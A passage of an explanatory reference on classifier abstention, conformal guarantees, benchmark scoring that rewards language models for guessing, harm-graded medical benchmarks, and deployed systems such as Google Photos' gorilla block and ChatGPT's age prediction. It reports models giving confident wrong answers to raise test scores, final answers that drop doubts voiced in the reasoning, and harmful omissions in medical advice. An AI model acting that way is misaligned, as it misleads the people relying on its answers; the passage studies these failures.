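The new method's average errors were between 4.2 and 5.5 percent, so it did not always stay within the limits. Kalan and colleagues prove that a rule that does not use randomness needs some slack, because in some problems keeping errors strictly below the limits would force the classifier to abstain on everything. The slack they allow shrinks as the square root of the number of examples in a class grows, so the rarest class gets the loosest guarantee. Strict limits can also require frequent abstention. On the telescope data, the classifier had to abstain on 43 percent of inputs to keep both errors near 5 percent, and a limit of 0.02 percent would be 250 times stricter.

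Developers may want to limit several things at once, such as errors, abstentions and differences between groups. *Randomized multi-class classification under system constraints* (Chzhen, Hebiri and Taturyan, 2025) gives a method that adds such limits to an existing classifier without retraining it. The method turns each limit into a penalty and picks the action with the lowest expected loss plus penalties. For example, a cap on the abstention rate becomes an abstention cost, which rises as the cap tightens. With uniform error costs and no limit besides this cap, the method reduces to Chow's rule.

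### What conformal methods guarantee

Conformal methods also choose a threshold from labeled examples that the model has not trained on, called a calibration set. In the basic version, the classifier gives a set of labels instead of one:

1. For each calibration example, record 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true class.
2. Find the value that 90 percent of these numbers do not exceed, with a small correction for the size of the calibration set.
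3. For a new input, include every class for which 1 minus its probability is no higher than this value.

The set of candidate classes contains the true class at least 90 percent of the time on average. Researchers call this rate "coverage", but it does not measure how often the classifier answers, so "inclusion rate" is clearer here. The classifier can answer when the set contains exactly one class and abstain otherwise.

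*Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention* (Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal, 2026) tested conformal prediction on rare classes, using seven kinds of model and 15 two-class datasets, including loan defaults, card fraud and truck failures. With one threshold for all examples, the prediction sets included the true class for only 30.5 percent of rare cases on average, against a target of 90 percent. For truck failures, which were 1.7 percent of the data, the figure was below 1 percent with one family of models. The method could still meet its overall target because nearly all examples belonged to the common class.

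Setting a separate threshold for each class, a method known as Mondrian conformal prediction, raised the inclusion rate for rare cases to 92.2 percent. The system then abstained on 38.3 percent of inputs. A more cautious version reached 97.7 percent and abstained on 71.9 percent.

The evidence that this saves money is weaker. A miss cost 10 and a false alarm cost 1. At a review cost of 0.5, Singh and colleagues report an average cost per input of 0.313, against 0.510 for an ordinary classifier with the best threshold for those costs. But in their main table, the ordinary classifier's cost is only 0.340. The most cautious version's cost in that table is 0.021, which is possible only if reviews are almost free, since it sends 71.9 percent of inputs to a person. Adding 0.5 for each review raises its cost to about 0.38, more than the ordinary classifier's. On the table's figures, the cautious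 version saves money only if a review costs less than about 0.44, and the basic version only if a review costs less than about 0.51.

*Conformal Risk Control* (2022) extends the idea from inclusion to other losses, such as the cost of wrong answers with abstentions counted as 0. If the highest possible cost is B and there are n calibration examples, the developer picks the least cautious threshold for which

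(total cost on the calibration set + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The expected cost on a new input is then at most α. This bound holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate, but it requires that the loss never increase as the threshold becomes more cautious. Selective risk can increase, as the last column of the risk-coverage table showed. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) deals with losses that can increase in this way.

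A very high cost means the guarantee requires many more calibration examples. If B is 1,000 and α is 0.1, the developer needs at least 9,999, even if the classifier makes no mistakes on them. With fewer, no threshold satisfies the formula, not even one that always abstains, so the developer has to fall back on abstaining every time. A single grave mistake above the threshold raises the requirement to 19,999.

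The guarantee holds on average over new inputs like those in the calibration set and over the random choice of that set. It does not cover any particular photograph or rare group. A classifier with a guaranteed error rate of 1 percent could be wrong about every member of a group that makes up 1 percent of the inputs. The guarantee also no longer holds if the new inputs differ from the calibration set, for example because people start taking photographs in darker places.

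### Why the costliest errors get through

In the earlier example, the classifier gave a photograph a 0.97 probability of showing a gorilla and a 0.03 probability of showing a person. Any confidence threshold up to 0.97 would let the label "gorilla" through. A threshold of 0.99 would block it, but would also block the label on every terrier photograph whose most likely breed has a probability below 0.99.

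The expected-cost rule requires high confidence only where an error would be serious. With the earlier costs, the classifier should abstain once the probability of a person exceeds 0.0002. But if the true probability is above that threshold and the network outputs 0.0001, the classifier still answers. The rule sets the threshold, but it works only if the network estimates very small probabilities accurately. The minimax rules described earlier depend less on these estimates but abstain far more often.

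The earlier figure of about 15,000 photographs for checking such a number comes from a short calculation. Suppose a tester collects m photographs that the classifier is about to label "gorilla" with a reported person probability of about 0.0001, and finds no people. If the true rate were 0.0002, the chance of this would be (1 − 0.0002)^m. This is the bound that Geifman and El-Yaniv use in step 4 of their method, for the case of no errors. Setting it to 5 percent gives

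m = ln(0.05) / ln(0.9998) ≈ 15,000

At the 99.9 percent certainty used on ImageNet, m is about 34,500. If the tester finds one person, they need about 23,700 photographs to reach 95 percent certainty.

A safe classifier may also fail the test. If the true rate is 0.0001, half the limit, the chance of finding no people in 15,000 photographs is only 22 percent. The photographs also have to be comparable, so easy pictures of other animals don't count. If one upload in 10,000 gets a confident "gorilla" label, finding 15,000 of them means searching 150 million uploads, and the test still checks only one kind of mistake.

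### Groups that gain least from abstention

Confident mistakes are often concentrated in particular groups of people or images. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) studied five datasets in which networks tend to rely on a misleading clue. In one, the task was to find fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. Doctors often drain the fluid with a tube, so a network can learn to look for the tube. It then tends to miss patients who have fluid but no tube or other device, who are the most likely to be undiagnosed.

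As the networks abstained more, average accuracy rose on all five datasets, but the group with the lowest accuracy improved less or became less accurate. On a set of sentence pairs, classifying only half the pairs instead of all of them raised the worst group's accuracy from 65 to 75 percent, while the next-worst group's rose from 77 to 95 percent. On three datasets, including the X-rays, the worst group's accuracy sometimes rose and sometimes fell. On a set of celebrity photographs labeled by hair color, it fell steadily, and the network was more likely to be wrong about the worst group's photographs when it was more confident.

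Jones and colleagues explain this using the margin, which is the network's confidence on an example, made negative if the answer is wrong. A threshold removes examples with margins near zero on either side. For a large family of symmetric distributions, including bell curves, they prove that abstaining steadily raises a group's accuracy if that accuracy starts above 50 percent, and steadily lowers it if it starts below. For example, suppose two groups' margins follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, and the classifier answers only when its confidence is above 1.

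| | Accuracy without abstaining | Share answered | Accuracy on answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 90% | 62% | 98% |
| Group 2 | 40% | 33% | 32% |

If group 2 makes up only 2 percent of the inputs, overall accuracy still rises from 89 to about 97.5 percent, so a developer who looks only at the average sees an improvement.

The researchers also compared each network with an imaginary classifier that gave the same number of right and wrong answers but chose them without regard to group. The real networks did worse than this on the worst group, so that group's lower starting accuracy doesn't fully explain its smaller gains. Training with group DRO, which minimizes the loss of whichever group is doing worst, largely fixed the problem, and the worst group's accuracy then rose consistently as coverage fell. However, group DRO requires a group label for each training example, which developers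 often don't have.

If the former employees were right that Google Photos' training images included too few Black people, a confidence threshold might have improved the app's overall accuracy without preventing its worst mistakes.

### Why better calibration may not help

*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) compares real classifiers with one that ranks its answers perfectly, so that it always abstains on its wrong answers first. The classifier in the risk-coverage table got 880 of 1,000 photographs right, so with a perfect ranking it could answer 88 percent of them without a mistake. It actually made 32 mistakes when it answered only 80 percent.

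They trace the gap to five causes. Some inputs are ambiguous for any model, and some models are too weak to learn the task. The confidence scores may rank answers in the wrong order. The test set may be too small to set the threshold accurately. Finally, training may be imperfect, or new data may differ from the old.

Calibration does little to improve the order of the confidence scores. If a correction lowers every score but keeps their order, a classifier that answers the top 80 percent of inputs will still answer the same ones. Temperature scaling can change the order slightly when there are many classes. In tests with three networks on photographs in 100 classes, it made the probabilities more accurate but left the gap largely unchanged. Averaging the outputs of five separately trained networks (an ensemble) reduced the gap most.

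Calibration still matters for the expected-cost rule, which uses a fixed probability, such as 0.0002, rather than a share of inputs. When costs are unequal, the classifier should also rank inputs by the expected cost of its best answer rather than by its confidence. Rabanser and Papernot define their gap for uniform costs and say that unequal costs would require extending both the perfect ranking and the list of causes.

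Their work suggests that a developer can check a model's confidence scores by training a second model to predict when the first will be wrong. If the second model predicts errors better than the scores do, the scores are ranking some answers badly. The developer could also train the second model to predict costs instead of errors, though it would have few grave mistakes to learn from.

### Ensembles, class thresholds and detectors for unfamiliar inputs

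An ensemble can help prevent a single grave mistake as well as improve the overall ranking, because one network's higher estimate can be enough to make the classifier abstain. Suppose that four networks give a photograph a 0.0001 chance of showing a person and the fifth gives it 0.05. The average is about 0.01, fifty times the limit of 0.0002, so the classifier abstains. But all five networks usually learn from the same photographs, and if these include too few people from some group, the networks may all make the same mistake. An ensemble of five also needs about five times the computing power.

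Setting a separate threshold for each class or group can keep an average from hiding a high error rate in one of them. The Mondrian method needs at least 4,999 calibration photographs of people to guarantee that the prediction set omits "person" for no more than 0.02 percent of people. That many photographs are easy to find, but the guarantee still allows many errors when people greatly outnumber gorillas. If users upload 10,000 photographs of people for every one of a gorilla, a failure rate of 0.02 percent amounts to two people per gorilla. If the classifier labels them all "gorilla", most of its "gorilla" labels are on photographs of people. To keep people below one in 5,000 of those labels, the failure rate would have to be about one in 50 million. The guarantee is also an average over all people, so it may not hold for a smaller group. Protecting that group requires thousands of photographs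 of its members and, for a group-specific threshold, knowing whether each new photograph shows one of them. Singh and colleagues warn that a class threshold is unreliable with fewer than about 50 calibration examples.

The third response is to detect inputs unlike the training data, as in the novelty rejection that Hendrickx and colleagues describe. A simple version uses conformal sets, which are empty when no class fits an input well enough. Singh and colleagues' system sends those cases to a person.

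Confidence alone is a poor way to detect data that differ from the training data. Rabanser and Papernot tested networks on artificially corrupted photographs and on tissue images from a hospital that had supplied no training data. The more the new data differed from the training data, the further the networks fell short of ranking all correct predictions above wrong ones, because they were often confidently wrong. Rabanser and Papernot conclude that abstention needs a better ranking or a way to detect such changes in the data.

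A moderately good detector could make a large difference. If one in 1,000 confident "gorilla" labels is really on a person, a detector that catches 80 percent of those cases lowers the rate to about one in 5,000. But the mislabeled photographs may resemble the network's training data. If that data includes many pictures of people, it includes faces, clothes and dim rooms, even if few of the pictures show people with dark skin. Developers also need a collection of real mistakes to measure how many the detector catches. If they use stand-ins, such as artificially darkened photographs, the detector may catch fewer real mistakes than the test suggests.

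## Scoring language models for wrong answers and for abstaining

A language model can abstain without a special output by writing "I don't know". But most question-answering tests give that reply 0 points, the same as a wrong answer. This scoring extends the uniform-cost default to abstention, and it favors models that guess.

### Why guessing pays

Suppose a model is asked for 365 people's birthdays and has no information about any of them. If it answers each question with a random date, it will get about one right. When a correct answer earns one point and both wrong answers and abstentions earn zero, this model will score about one point more than a model that always abstains, despite giving about 364 wrong dates.

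Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that if a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, abstaining is never the best choice, whatever the model's beliefs, because at least one possible answer has some chance of being right. They argue that this is why hallucinations (confident, plausible falsehoods) persist. Developers use test scores to choose training methods and models, so a method that replaces guesses with "I don't know" can appear to make a model worse.

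Their account of how hallucinations first arise also relies on classification. A model first learns to imitate a large body of text, and its probabilities can then be used to classify statements as valid or false. Let N be the number of plausible false statements, and let the classifier accept a statement if the model would write it with probability above 1/N. The classifier is tested on an equal mix of valid statements and random false ones, so each false statement makes up 1/(2N) of the test. If the classifier wrongly accepts a false statement, the model writes that statement with probability above 1/N, which is more than twice its share of the test. Apart from corrections for calibration and for the number of valid statements, the model's rate of false statements is therefore at least twice the classifier's error rate.

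No classifier can recognize a birthday that follows no pattern and is missing from the training data. If 20 percent of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong after pretraining. Later training can teach it to abstain instead, but accuracy tests give no credit for abstaining.

A successor paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6 percent right and 76.8 percent wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0 percent right and 20.8 percent wrong, and abstained on the rest. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, although it gave almost four times as many wrong answers.

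### Ten popular benchmarks

Kalai and colleagues (2025) reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The nine include GPQA (graduate-level science), SWE-bench (software repairs) and Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields).

The tenth, WildBench, uses language models to grade replies out of 10. Under its instructions, a reply that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4 points, and a fair reply with problems such as factual errors gets 5 or 6. An invented answer can therefore still score higher than an honest "I don't know".

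Humanity's Last Exam also reports a calibration error, but this does not measure hallucination. As Kalai and colleagues point out, a model that always invented an answer and gave it 0 percent confidence would be perfectly calibrated.

Ten benchmarks are a small sample, and right-or-wrong scoring suits some of them better than others. A programmer who runs automatic tests on a proposed bug fix loses little if it fails, so a failed attempt may be no worse than no attempt. A wrong birthday or drug dose is more dangerous because the person asking often can't check it.

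### A stated penalty for mistakes

The remedy in the 2025 paper is to add an instruction to each question. It asks the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, and explains that a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a mistake loses t/(1 − t). If the model has a probability p of being right, then

expected score for answering = p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above 0 exactly when p is above t. The penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points for t = 0.75 (the 2025 paper misprints this as 2) and 0.9/0.1 = 9 points for t = 0.9. The table shows the expected score for answering, calculated for this reference; abstaining always scores 0.

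| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty 1 (t = 0.5) | Penalty 3 (t = 0.75) | Penalty 9 (t = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 10% | 0.10 | −0.80 | −2.60 | −8.00 |

A model with 80 percent confidence in its answer should give it when the penalty for a wrong answer is 3 and abstain when the penalty is 9. This follows Chow's rule with an abstention cost of 1 − t, where t is the confidence threshold for answering.

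Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea that the SAT once used. Kalai and colleagues want test makers to state the penalty in the question, and to add it to the benchmarks developers already care about instead of creating more hallucination tests. They agree that the penalty would ideally reflect real harm, but consider this impractical because harm depends on the application and the user. A stated penalty can be somewhat arbitrary and still be fair, because every model is given the rules. If the penalty is unstated, whether a cautious model outscores a bold one depends on the penalty used.

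### Does stating the penalty work?

The 2026 paper tests the idea on SimpleQA with four leading models of the time. It compares each model's ordinary answers with a safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. When the instructions specified no penalty, the model chose the better of its two answers instead. Each cell shows the average score without the safeguard, then with it.

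| Model | Penalty 0, not stated | Penalty 0, stated | Penalty 1, not stated | Penalty 1, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

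The safeguard lowers every model's score in the first column, which is ordinary accuracy. When the scoring is stated, the safeguard raises every model's score at both penalties, so a developer has a reason to adopt it. Stating the penalty also helped without the safeguard. GPT-5's score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 when it was told that each mistake would lose a point.

But the models did not adjust enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below 0 without the safeguard, so they would have scored higher by abstaining on every question. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means fewer than 75 percent of a model's answers were right, even though the instructions made answering worthwhile only when the chance of being right was above 75 percent.

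Kalai and colleagues concede that people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question, so tests without one are more realistic. This is a serious limitation of tests that state a threshold, because a model could learn to abstain when a question mentions penalties and keep guessing when it doesn't. A test with hidden penalties suited to each question could also check whether a model can identify which mistakes are serious, although Kalai and colleagues note that assessing different harms is hard.

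### How often leading models guess

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, uses a penalty of 1 for wrong answers in its AA-Omniscience test. The original version, which Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) describe in *AA-Omniscience*, has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. The answers are short and exact, and the models can't look them up. The testers tell each model to answer only if it is confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong. Another language model then grades the replies. A right answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores −1, and a partly right answer or an abstention scores 0. The net score is the average times 100, so it ranges from −100 to 100.

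The firm also publishes a "hallucination rate", which measures how often a model guesses when it does not know:

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly right answers + abstentions)

The hallucination rate is the share of the questions a model didn't get right that it answered wrongly instead of abstaining. In 2025, GPT-5 got 39 percent of the questions right and had a hallucination rate of 81 percent, so it answered about 49 percent of all questions wrongly. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest net score, at only 4.8. It got slightly fewer questions right than GPT-5, 36 percent, but guessed less often. Only three of the 36 models scored above 0, so a model that always abstained, and therefore scored 0, would have come fourth.

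Scores have risen a lot since then. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an October 2026 revision that dropped questions that had become too easy, Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4 percent, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11 percent. Other leading models still have rates of about 50 percent or more. Artificial Analysis reported 50 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 in late October and 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The rate can change quickly between generations. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that it had fallen from 92 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 percent for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy.

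The ranking depends heavily on the penalty. For the table, we used the published scores and rates to estimate how many questions each model got right and wrong, then rescored the same answers with other penalties.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Score, penalty 0 | Penalty 1 | Penalty 3 | Penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 59 | 54 | 45 | 18 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 65 | 48 | 13 | −91 |
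| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 68 | 46 | 2 | −130 |
| Always abstains | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Claude Fable 5.1 scores highest of the three models when wrong answers carry no penalty and lowest when the penalty is more than slight. With a penalty of 9, both Claude models score lower than a model that never answers. They might have abstained more if the testers had announced that penalty, so the last two columns may understate how well they could have scored.

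A model can have a low hallucination rate and still not be useful. In the 2025 test, Claude 4.5 Haiku had a low rate, 26 percent, but got only 16 percent of the questions right.

### Questions that nobody could answer

AA-Omniscience asks about facts that the model may not know. Other questions have no definite answer, or leave out information needed to answer them. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a dog owner whose vet has prescribed 5 milligrams of a drug per kilogram. The owner asks how much to give but doesn't state the dog's weight.

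AbstentionBench combines 20 datasets and includes more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some contain a false premise, some depend on personal opinion, and some concern events after the model's training. For three of the datasets, the researchers deleted the background needed to solve mathematics and science problems. A small language model classified each reply as an abstention or not, and a reply that asked for the missing detail could count as one. Its labels matched human labels 88 percent of the time.

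None of the 20 models did well throughout. They nearly always abstained on one set of questions with unknown answers, and almost never on a set of medical questions. Making a model larger had almost no effect. Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning abstained 24 percent less often, on average, than the versions without it. Letting them reason for longer made their answers more accurate but generally made abstention worse. The final answer sometimes left out doubts expressed in the written reasoning. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025), a follow-up on unsolvable problems, likewise found that reasoning models often fail to abstain even though they internally represent whether a problem is solvable.

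These models date from 2025 or earlier, and the AA-Omniscience results show how much newer models can differ. A carefully written system prompt (standing instructions from the developer) made even these older models abstain more often, though Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that it fixed the underlying problem.

### Rewarding abstention during training

AbstentionBench also offers some evidence for the incentive explanation. Kirichenko and colleagues tested Tülu 3, a series of models whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. The last stage rewarded the model for answers that a program could verify as correct, and it made abstention worse. This would be expected if "I don't know" counted as a failure when rewards were assigned, but the result comes from a single series.

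Developers could use the confidence-target score as the training reward instead, so that an abstention scores higher than a mistake. But a large penalty for mistakes could push a model toward abstaining on everything, leaving few right answers for training to reinforce. For example, a model that gets 60 percent of its answers right but can't tell which ones would lose an average of 3 points per answer with a penalty of 9. With a penalty of 1, it would gain an average of 0.2 points per answer, so starting with a smaller penalty might avoid the problem. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest including unanswerable questions in reasoning training, which would give the model examples where abstaining is clearly right.

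### Abstaining when checking scientific claims

A system can also leave the decision to abstain to a separate program. Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, tested this on scientific claims and biomedical questions:

1. A language model breaks the claim into conditions that must hold for it to be true, and marks the critical ones.
2. A separate, smaller model compares each condition with sentences of evidence, and estimates how strongly they support or contradict it.
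3. A fixed rule combines the results. One contradicted critical condition is enough to reject a claim, while accepting it requires support for all of them.
4. The confidence score is the largest gap between support and contradiction for any critical condition. The system abstains if this is below a threshold.

Abdaljalil and colleagues tested six language models on two datasets. On SciFact, a set of scientific claims, the error rate was about 60 percent when the system answered everything and about 51 percent when it abstained on 20 percent of the claims. On PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical abstracts, abstaining on 20 percent of the questions raised the error rate slightly for all six models. With GPT-4o mini, for example, it rose from 51.5 to 56.0 percent. Abdaljalil and colleagues write that abstention often halves the error rate, but their figures for abstaining on 10 and 20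 percent of questions do not show this, so any such gain must come from abstaining much more often.

The confidence score may be part of the problem because it uses only the most clear-cut condition. A claim with one well-supported condition and two doubtful ones still gets high confidence. The study also assumes that wrongly accepting a claim is worse than wrongly rejecting one, but its error rates count both equally.

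### One penalty for every error

The confidence-target penalty separates mistakes from abstentions, but it is the same for every mistake. With t = 0.75, a model loses 3 points whether it invents the meaning of an acronym or a drug dose.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their method ignores the size of errors. A test maker could set a larger penalty for questions about doses, but varying the penalty by question would not always be enough. In an example from their 2026 paper, an elevator sign gives the maximum load, and overstating that load is worse than a small mistake elsewhere. Understating it only wastes space, so the penalty has to depend on the answer as well as the question. That requires a cost matrix or someone to grade the possible answers.

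### Grading medical advice by harm

In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) had doctors do that grading. Their benchmark starts with 100 cases based on real messages in which general physicians asked specialists for advice. It adds ten variants of each case, which change details but not the right advice, for a total of 1,100. The researchers listed 4,249 actions a doctor might take in these cases, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, and three physicians rated each action from 1 to 9.

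| Rating | Meaning | Error | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 8, 7 | Should recommend | Leaving it out (omission) | Severe, moderate, mild |
| 6, 5, 4 | Uncertain | None | None |
| 3, 2, 1 | Should not recommend | Recommending it (commission) | Mild, moderate, severe |

An error counted as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe. The main score gives more weight to more severe errors. For a simple urinary infection, leaving out the urine test is an error of omission, and prescribing opioids for the pain is one of commission.

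In a study of 20 language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before answering, 2.9 to 24.6 percent of cases contained a potentially severe error, depending on the system. More than 80 percent of the severe errors were omissions, so a test that checked only for false or dangerous statements would have missed most of them.

The study also scored a policy of doing nothing, which was potentially severely harmful in 37 percent of cases, more than any of the language models. By contrast, always abstaining would have come fourth of 36 in the first AA-Omniscience test, which did not penalize unanswered questions. However, a real system that declines to advise may refer the patient to a specialist, which would usually do less harm than leaving the patient untreated.

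Wu and colleagues measured the harm that could follow if a doctor treated the advice as complete, not harm to actual patients. Many omissions concerned counseling or follow-up, which a doctor might add anyway. The automatic grader was also strict and often counted an action as missing if the advice implied it without stating it. The requirement for unanimity, however, lowered the number of errors rated severe, because an error that two of the three physicians considered severe counted only as moderate.

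Other tests also grade the harm of saying too little. *IatroBench* (2026) scores omissions in medical replies from 0 to 4. In one harm-reduction scenario, GPT-5.2's replies averaged 3.2, while four of the five other models averaged 0.2 or less. Physicians' ratings are expensive, so *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) uses a panel of language models to judge harm instead. That makes it practical to grade many more replies, but the panel could misjudge the severity of particular kinds of error, as language models have done before.

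## Deployed systems that withhold an answer or restrict by default

Benchmark makers can count harmful omissions because they have already worked out the right advice, but developers of a deployed product have no such answers to check against and rarely learn what would have happened if it had answered. Google's photo search, ChatGPT's age prediction and Anthropic's misuse filters all withhold or restrict something because one kind of mistake is much worse than the other. All three do this automatically, without passing doubtful cases to a person.

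### The missing gorillas

After Alciné's complaint in 2015, Google said it was "appalled and genuinely sorry", and an executive said the app would stop labeling groups of photos "gorilla". According to PetaPixel's *Google's Photos App is Still Unable to Find Gorillas*, the executive also promised longer-term work on recognizing dark-skinned faces better and on words to be careful about in photos of people.

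WIRED's *When It Comes to Gorillas, Google Photos Remains Blind* (2018) describes a test of Google Photos on 40,000 images, many of animals. The app found pandas and poodles but returned nothing for "gorilla", "chimp", "chimpanzee" or "monkey". Google confirmed that it had blocked all four words. Searches for baboons, gibbons, marmosets and orangutans still worked, and the app found capuchin and colobus monkeys when the search left out the word "monkey".

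When The New York Times tested the app on 44 images in 2023, the app no longer found baboons or orangutans either. Apple's photo app performed much the same. Lemurs were the only primates that either company's app recognized, although a search for "gorilla" on Apple's app returned a picture of Gorilla Tape because the word appeared in the image. Apple declined to comment. A Google spokesman said the company had decided that the benefit of labeling monkeys and apes "does not outweigh the risk of harm". Amazon's app answered a search for gorillas with a mixture of primates, so users had to pick out the gorillas themselves.

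The 2023 results may not describe the search that people use today, because Google has changed it since then. In September 2024, Google introduced photo searches in everyday language and gave some American users early access to Ask Photos, which uses its Gemini models. *Improved search in Google Photos* (Aspinall, 2024), which announced these changes, doesn't mention primates. Museum of Failure's undated page *Google PHOTOS* states that the block is still in place nearly a decade after the error, but it reports no test.

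### What removing a label achieves

Google removed "gorilla" as an answer, but its software may still recognize the animal. The New York Times also gave an image of a gorilla to Google Lens, a separate image-search tool. Lens did not name the animal but returned pictures of other gorillas. Google deleted the cost matrix's row for predicting "gorilla" but kept the column for photographs that show one.

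Removing one label can fail to prevent an insult, because the label that replaces it may also be insulting. If the app had dropped "gorilla" and applied its next most probable label, it might have labeled Alciné's photograph "chimpanzee". That may be why Google blocked similar labels too.

The block is very reliable for the words it covers. An app that never uses a word can't insult anyone with it, even when its classifier is confidently wrong and the expected-cost rule would fail.

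Whether the block is worthwhile depends on how often the classifier would make the mistake. Mitchell told The New York Times that because billions of people use Google's services, even an error that affects one user in a billion will become known. WIRED put the number of Google Photos users at 500 million in 2018. This reference's own calculation assumes that each user has 1,000 photographs of people and that, without the block, the classifier would label one in a billion of them "gorilla". That would produce 500 insults. With the costs used earlier, 1,000 for each insult and 0.2 for each gorilla photograph that its owner can't find, the block is worthwhile only if users have fewer than 2.5 million gorilla photographs in total, or one for every 200 users. At an error rate of one in a million, it would be worthwhile if they had fewer than five each on average.

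Outsiders can't settle the question because, according to The New York Times, Google never let users judge its efforts to improve the technology. Vicente Ordóñez, a computer vision researcher, speculated to the newspaper that Google and Apple might now be able to tell primates from people but did not want to risk their reputations. The companies therefore have a reason to keep the block for longer than their users would want, since a new insult would make headlines, while a failed search does them almost no harm. The block inconveniences people with pictures of primates, few of whom seem to complain. The New York Times cites one iPhone user who did, in 2019.

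The block does not prevent errors that nobody has seen yet. Years after the Photos incident, Google's Nest security camera mistook some Black people for animals, according to a person who worked at Google at the time. Google found the error in internal testing and fixed it before customers could use the product. Two former employees said the company had missed the original Photos problem partly because it had not asked enough employees to try the app before launch. Wider testing could catch many kinds of offensive mistakes, including ones that no list of blocked words would cover.

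### Treating uncertain users as under 18

OpenAI began using age prediction in ChatGPT on January 20, 2026, with the European Union to follow some weeks later (Panzer, 2026, *OpenAI Rolls Out Age Prediction for ChatGPT Users*). A model estimates whether each account belongs to someone under 18. The signals it uses include how long the account has existed, when the person is usually active, how their use changes over time, and any age they have stated (Help Net Security, *OpenAI adds age prediction to ChatGPT to strengthen teen safety*).

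OpenAI had set out its policy for doubtful cases in an earlier plan, *Building towards age prediction*. If the company is not confident about someone's age, or has incomplete information, it will "default to the under-18 experience". Under the plan, that version blocks graphic sexual content, and in rare cases of acute distress OpenAI may involve the police. An adult misclassified as a minor could therefore face police involvement as well as refused requests.

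ChatGPT uses the restricted version both when a user is probably a teenager and when it can't tell, so restricting takes the place of abstaining. The two-class threshold from earlier sections applies. If treating a teenager as an adult costs 19 and treating an adult as a teenager costs 1, ChatGPT should restrict any account with more than a 5 percent chance of belonging to a teenager. These costs, like the other figures in this example, are this reference's own.

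Adults who are wrongly restricted can appeal. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, a help page, explains that a user whose account moves to the teen version gets an email and a prompt to verify their age, and that ChatGPT removes the restrictions if they turn out to be 18 or older. An adult who has used the full version before can also be moved, because predictions change over time. The appeal lowers the cost of a false alarm, which justifies more caution. If proving their age has a cost of only 0.2 for an adult, and every wrongly restricted adult does so, the threshold falls from 5 percent to about 1 percent, and more adults have to prove their age.

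OpenAI's wording is consistent with very different thresholds. *Our approach to age prediction* describes a model that estimates whether an account "likely" belongs to a minor, which would fit a threshold of 50 percent. According to the help page, an account may move if a new prediction suggests that its owner "may be under 18", which would fit a much lower threshold.

Appeals also reveal only some of the system's mistakes. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 accounts belong to teenagers, and the system restricts 90 of them along with 90 of the 900 adults. If 60 of those adults prove their age, OpenAI would see 60 successful appeals out of 180 restrictions and could conclude that a third of the restrictions were wrong, when half were. The other 30 adults did not bother to appeal or did not want to prove their age, so OpenAI could not distinguish them from teenagers in its records.

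The ten teenagers whom the system missed do not appear among the appeals, because a teenager with the adult version has no reason to complain. A company that adjusted its threshold in response to appeals would hear only from people who wanted it looser. Help Net Security reports that live use lets OpenAI see which signals improve accuracy, but OpenAI can measure accuracy only as well as it knows users' true ages. If it learns those ages mainly from adults who appealed, it will learn little about missed teenagers. A test on volunteers of known age, including teenagers who had not stated their age to ChatGPT, would measure both kinds of error.

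### Sending risky requests to a weaker model

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with filters that look for dangerous requests in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. The filters are smaller AI systems, separate from the main model. At launch, when a filter detected such a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead and the user saw a notice. Anthropic described this "fallback" as a far better experience than an outright refusal. The filters also covered attempts to copy Fable 5's abilities into competing models.

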